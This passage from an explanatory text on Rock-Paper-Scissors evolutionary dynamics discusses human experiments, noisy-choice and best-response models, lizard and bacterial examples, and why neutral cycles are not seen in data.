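Suppose Rock is slightly too common. Paper players then win more often and stay put, while Scissors players lose more often and tend to move to Paper. Paper becomes the most common action, and by the same process Scissors follows. The rule does not depend on the size of a win, which may be why the speed hardly depended on a. The last column shows the speeds the rule gives when its six probabilities are estimated from the players' choices, with no other adjustment. An alternative model in which players respond only to their own previous action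 gives almost no rotation.

### Other rules that fit

Under best-response dynamics, the population moves straight towards the current best reply. In the unstable game of Cason and colleagues, it ends up on a triangular loop inside the boundary, with a time average of 24% Rock, 31% Paper and 45% Scissors. Tests rejected the Nash equilibrium as the time average in all five unstable treatments (four of the main game and one of its relabelled version), but rejected the loop's average in only two. The observed cycles were smaller than the loop, whose average squared distance from equilibrium is 0.187.

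Adding noise to the rule makes its cycles smaller. If people choose each option with probability proportional to exp(k × payoff), where k measures precision, the eigenvalues near equilibrium are approximately k times the replicator eigenvalues, minus one. With k = 0.2, they are about 0.2 ± 3.1i in the unstable game and −2.2 ± 3.1i in the stable one. Noisy choice thus rotates like the replicator equation but with constant damping. In the unstable game, this produces a limit cycle of moderate size. The imaginary parts are the same in both games, so the cycles should be equally fast, and Cason and colleagues found no significant difference in speed.

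They attribute the persistent cycles in the stable game to large steps. In their simulations with k = 0.2, the stable equilibrium becomes unstable once the population closes more than about 30% of the gap to its target in one step. If large steps are the cause, cycles should be wider in treatments with larger steps. The results in their experiment's table mostly fit this prediction, except that the unstable game had wider cycles with instant adjustment than with rounds and mixtures. They worked out this explanation after collecting the data, so it still needs a separate test.

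In *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013) measured 0.029 laps per round in 12 groups of six and accounted for it with a noisy-choice rule. That rule assumes that players know what the whole group did, which players in the 2014 experiment did not. Because so many rules predict the right direction, Wang, Chen and Wang (2016), in *Testability of evolutionary game dynamics based on experimental economics data*, also compare models by angular momentum and speed. Testing whether wide laps take longer than narrow ones would distinguish ordinary from logarithmic payoffs, but it would need cleaner loops than these experiments produced.

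The newest evidence comes from games in which players choose a value, such as a price, from a continuous range. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenmanifold in Game*, reanalysed six treatments from two such experiments, one of which Charness, Friedman, Gong and Smith published in 2026. They divided the range into intervals and linearised the replicator equation at the equilibrium. Each complex eigenvector predicts a pattern of net flow between every pair of intervals.

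In one treatment of the 2026 experiment, players lowered their choices in many small steps and occasionally jumped back up. In another, they raised their choices gradually and jumped down. The fastest-rotating eigenvector predicted this reversal without any fitting to the data. The reanalysis probably overstates the statistical significance, because it treats up to 4,950 flows from the same players as separate observations. It also can't single out the replicator equation. Earlier comparisons found that other rules give much the same flow patterns, and the test leaves out the eigenvalues, which determine speed and growth.

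### Lizards and bacteria

Male side-blotched lizards have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange-throated males hold large territories and take females from blue-throated neighbours. Blue-throated males guard their mates well enough to keep out yellow-throated males, which resemble females and slip into the territories of orange-throated males. In *The rock-paper-scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996), Sinervo and Lively estimated payoffs from field records of how many females each type of male held or shared. Their model predicted that the frequencies of the three types would oscillate, and they did so over six years of observation.

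Six yearly counts cover roughly one cycle, which is enough to show the order of succession but not whether the cycle returns to its starting point, widens or shrinks. The replicator equation also assumes that sons inherit their fathers' strategy. Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) identified the genetic basis of the colours in *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*.

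Kerr, Riley and colleagues, in *Local dispersal promotes biodiversity in a real-life game of rock–paper–scissors*, created a similar cycle in 2002 with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. One strain makes a toxin that kills the second, and the third is resistant to it. The sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance impairs the uptake of nutrients. The resistant strain outgrows the toxic one because it doesn't carry the genes for the toxin. The payoffs are differences in growth and killing that the experimenters can measure by growing the strains together in the laboratory.

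In experiments lasting about a week, the three strains coexisted when cells interacted and spread only locally. Toma reports in *The diversity game* that when cells mixed widely, diversity collapsed quickly and the resistant strain won. Only the well-mixed case matches the replicator equation's assumption that every individual can meet every other. In the equation no strain ever disappears completely, but in a flask the last sensitive cell can die, leaving the toxic strain with no strain it can beat.

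### Why neutral cycles don't survive in data

When one population plays Rock-Paper-Scissors, the loops close and volume stays constant only if the gain from a win, w, exactly equals the loss from a defeat, l. If w is 5% larger, each lap near the centre ends about 8% closer in, and after ten laps the distance from the centre is about 41% of what it was. Experimenters can make the points balance exactly, but they can't ensure that a win pleases people as much as a loss annoys them. With two populations, volume is constant whatever the payoffs, so this objection doesn't apply, but the others still do.

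Experimentation, or mutation, also pulls orbits towards the equilibrium. With w = l = 1, if one individual in fifty switches to a random strategy per unit of time, each lap is a fifth narrower than the last. In *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025), an equilibrium repels every orbit out to the boundary when the environment is constant, but random environmental variation of intermediate strength produces a stable cycle around it.

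Small group size is the greatest obstacle to testing these predictions. A group of six choosing among three strategies has only 28 possible states, far too few to follow the area of a small patch. If its members choose at random, the group is typically 0.33 from the centre of the triangle, which is only 0.41 from the nearest edge. Noise this large hides any neutral loop, and it can keep a damped cycle going by repeatedly pushing the group off equilibrium.

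Without experimentation, chance eventually removes a strategy. *Dormancy stabilizes non-transitive competitive dynamics* (2026) points out that one of the two remaining types then always beats the other and takes over. *Markov Chains of Evolutionary Games with a Small Number of Players* (2025) finds that small populations of best responders also always end up with everyone playing the same strategy. The students in Wang, Xu and Zhou's experiment kept changing actions for 300 rounds, which sustained their cycles but also rules out exact volume preservation.
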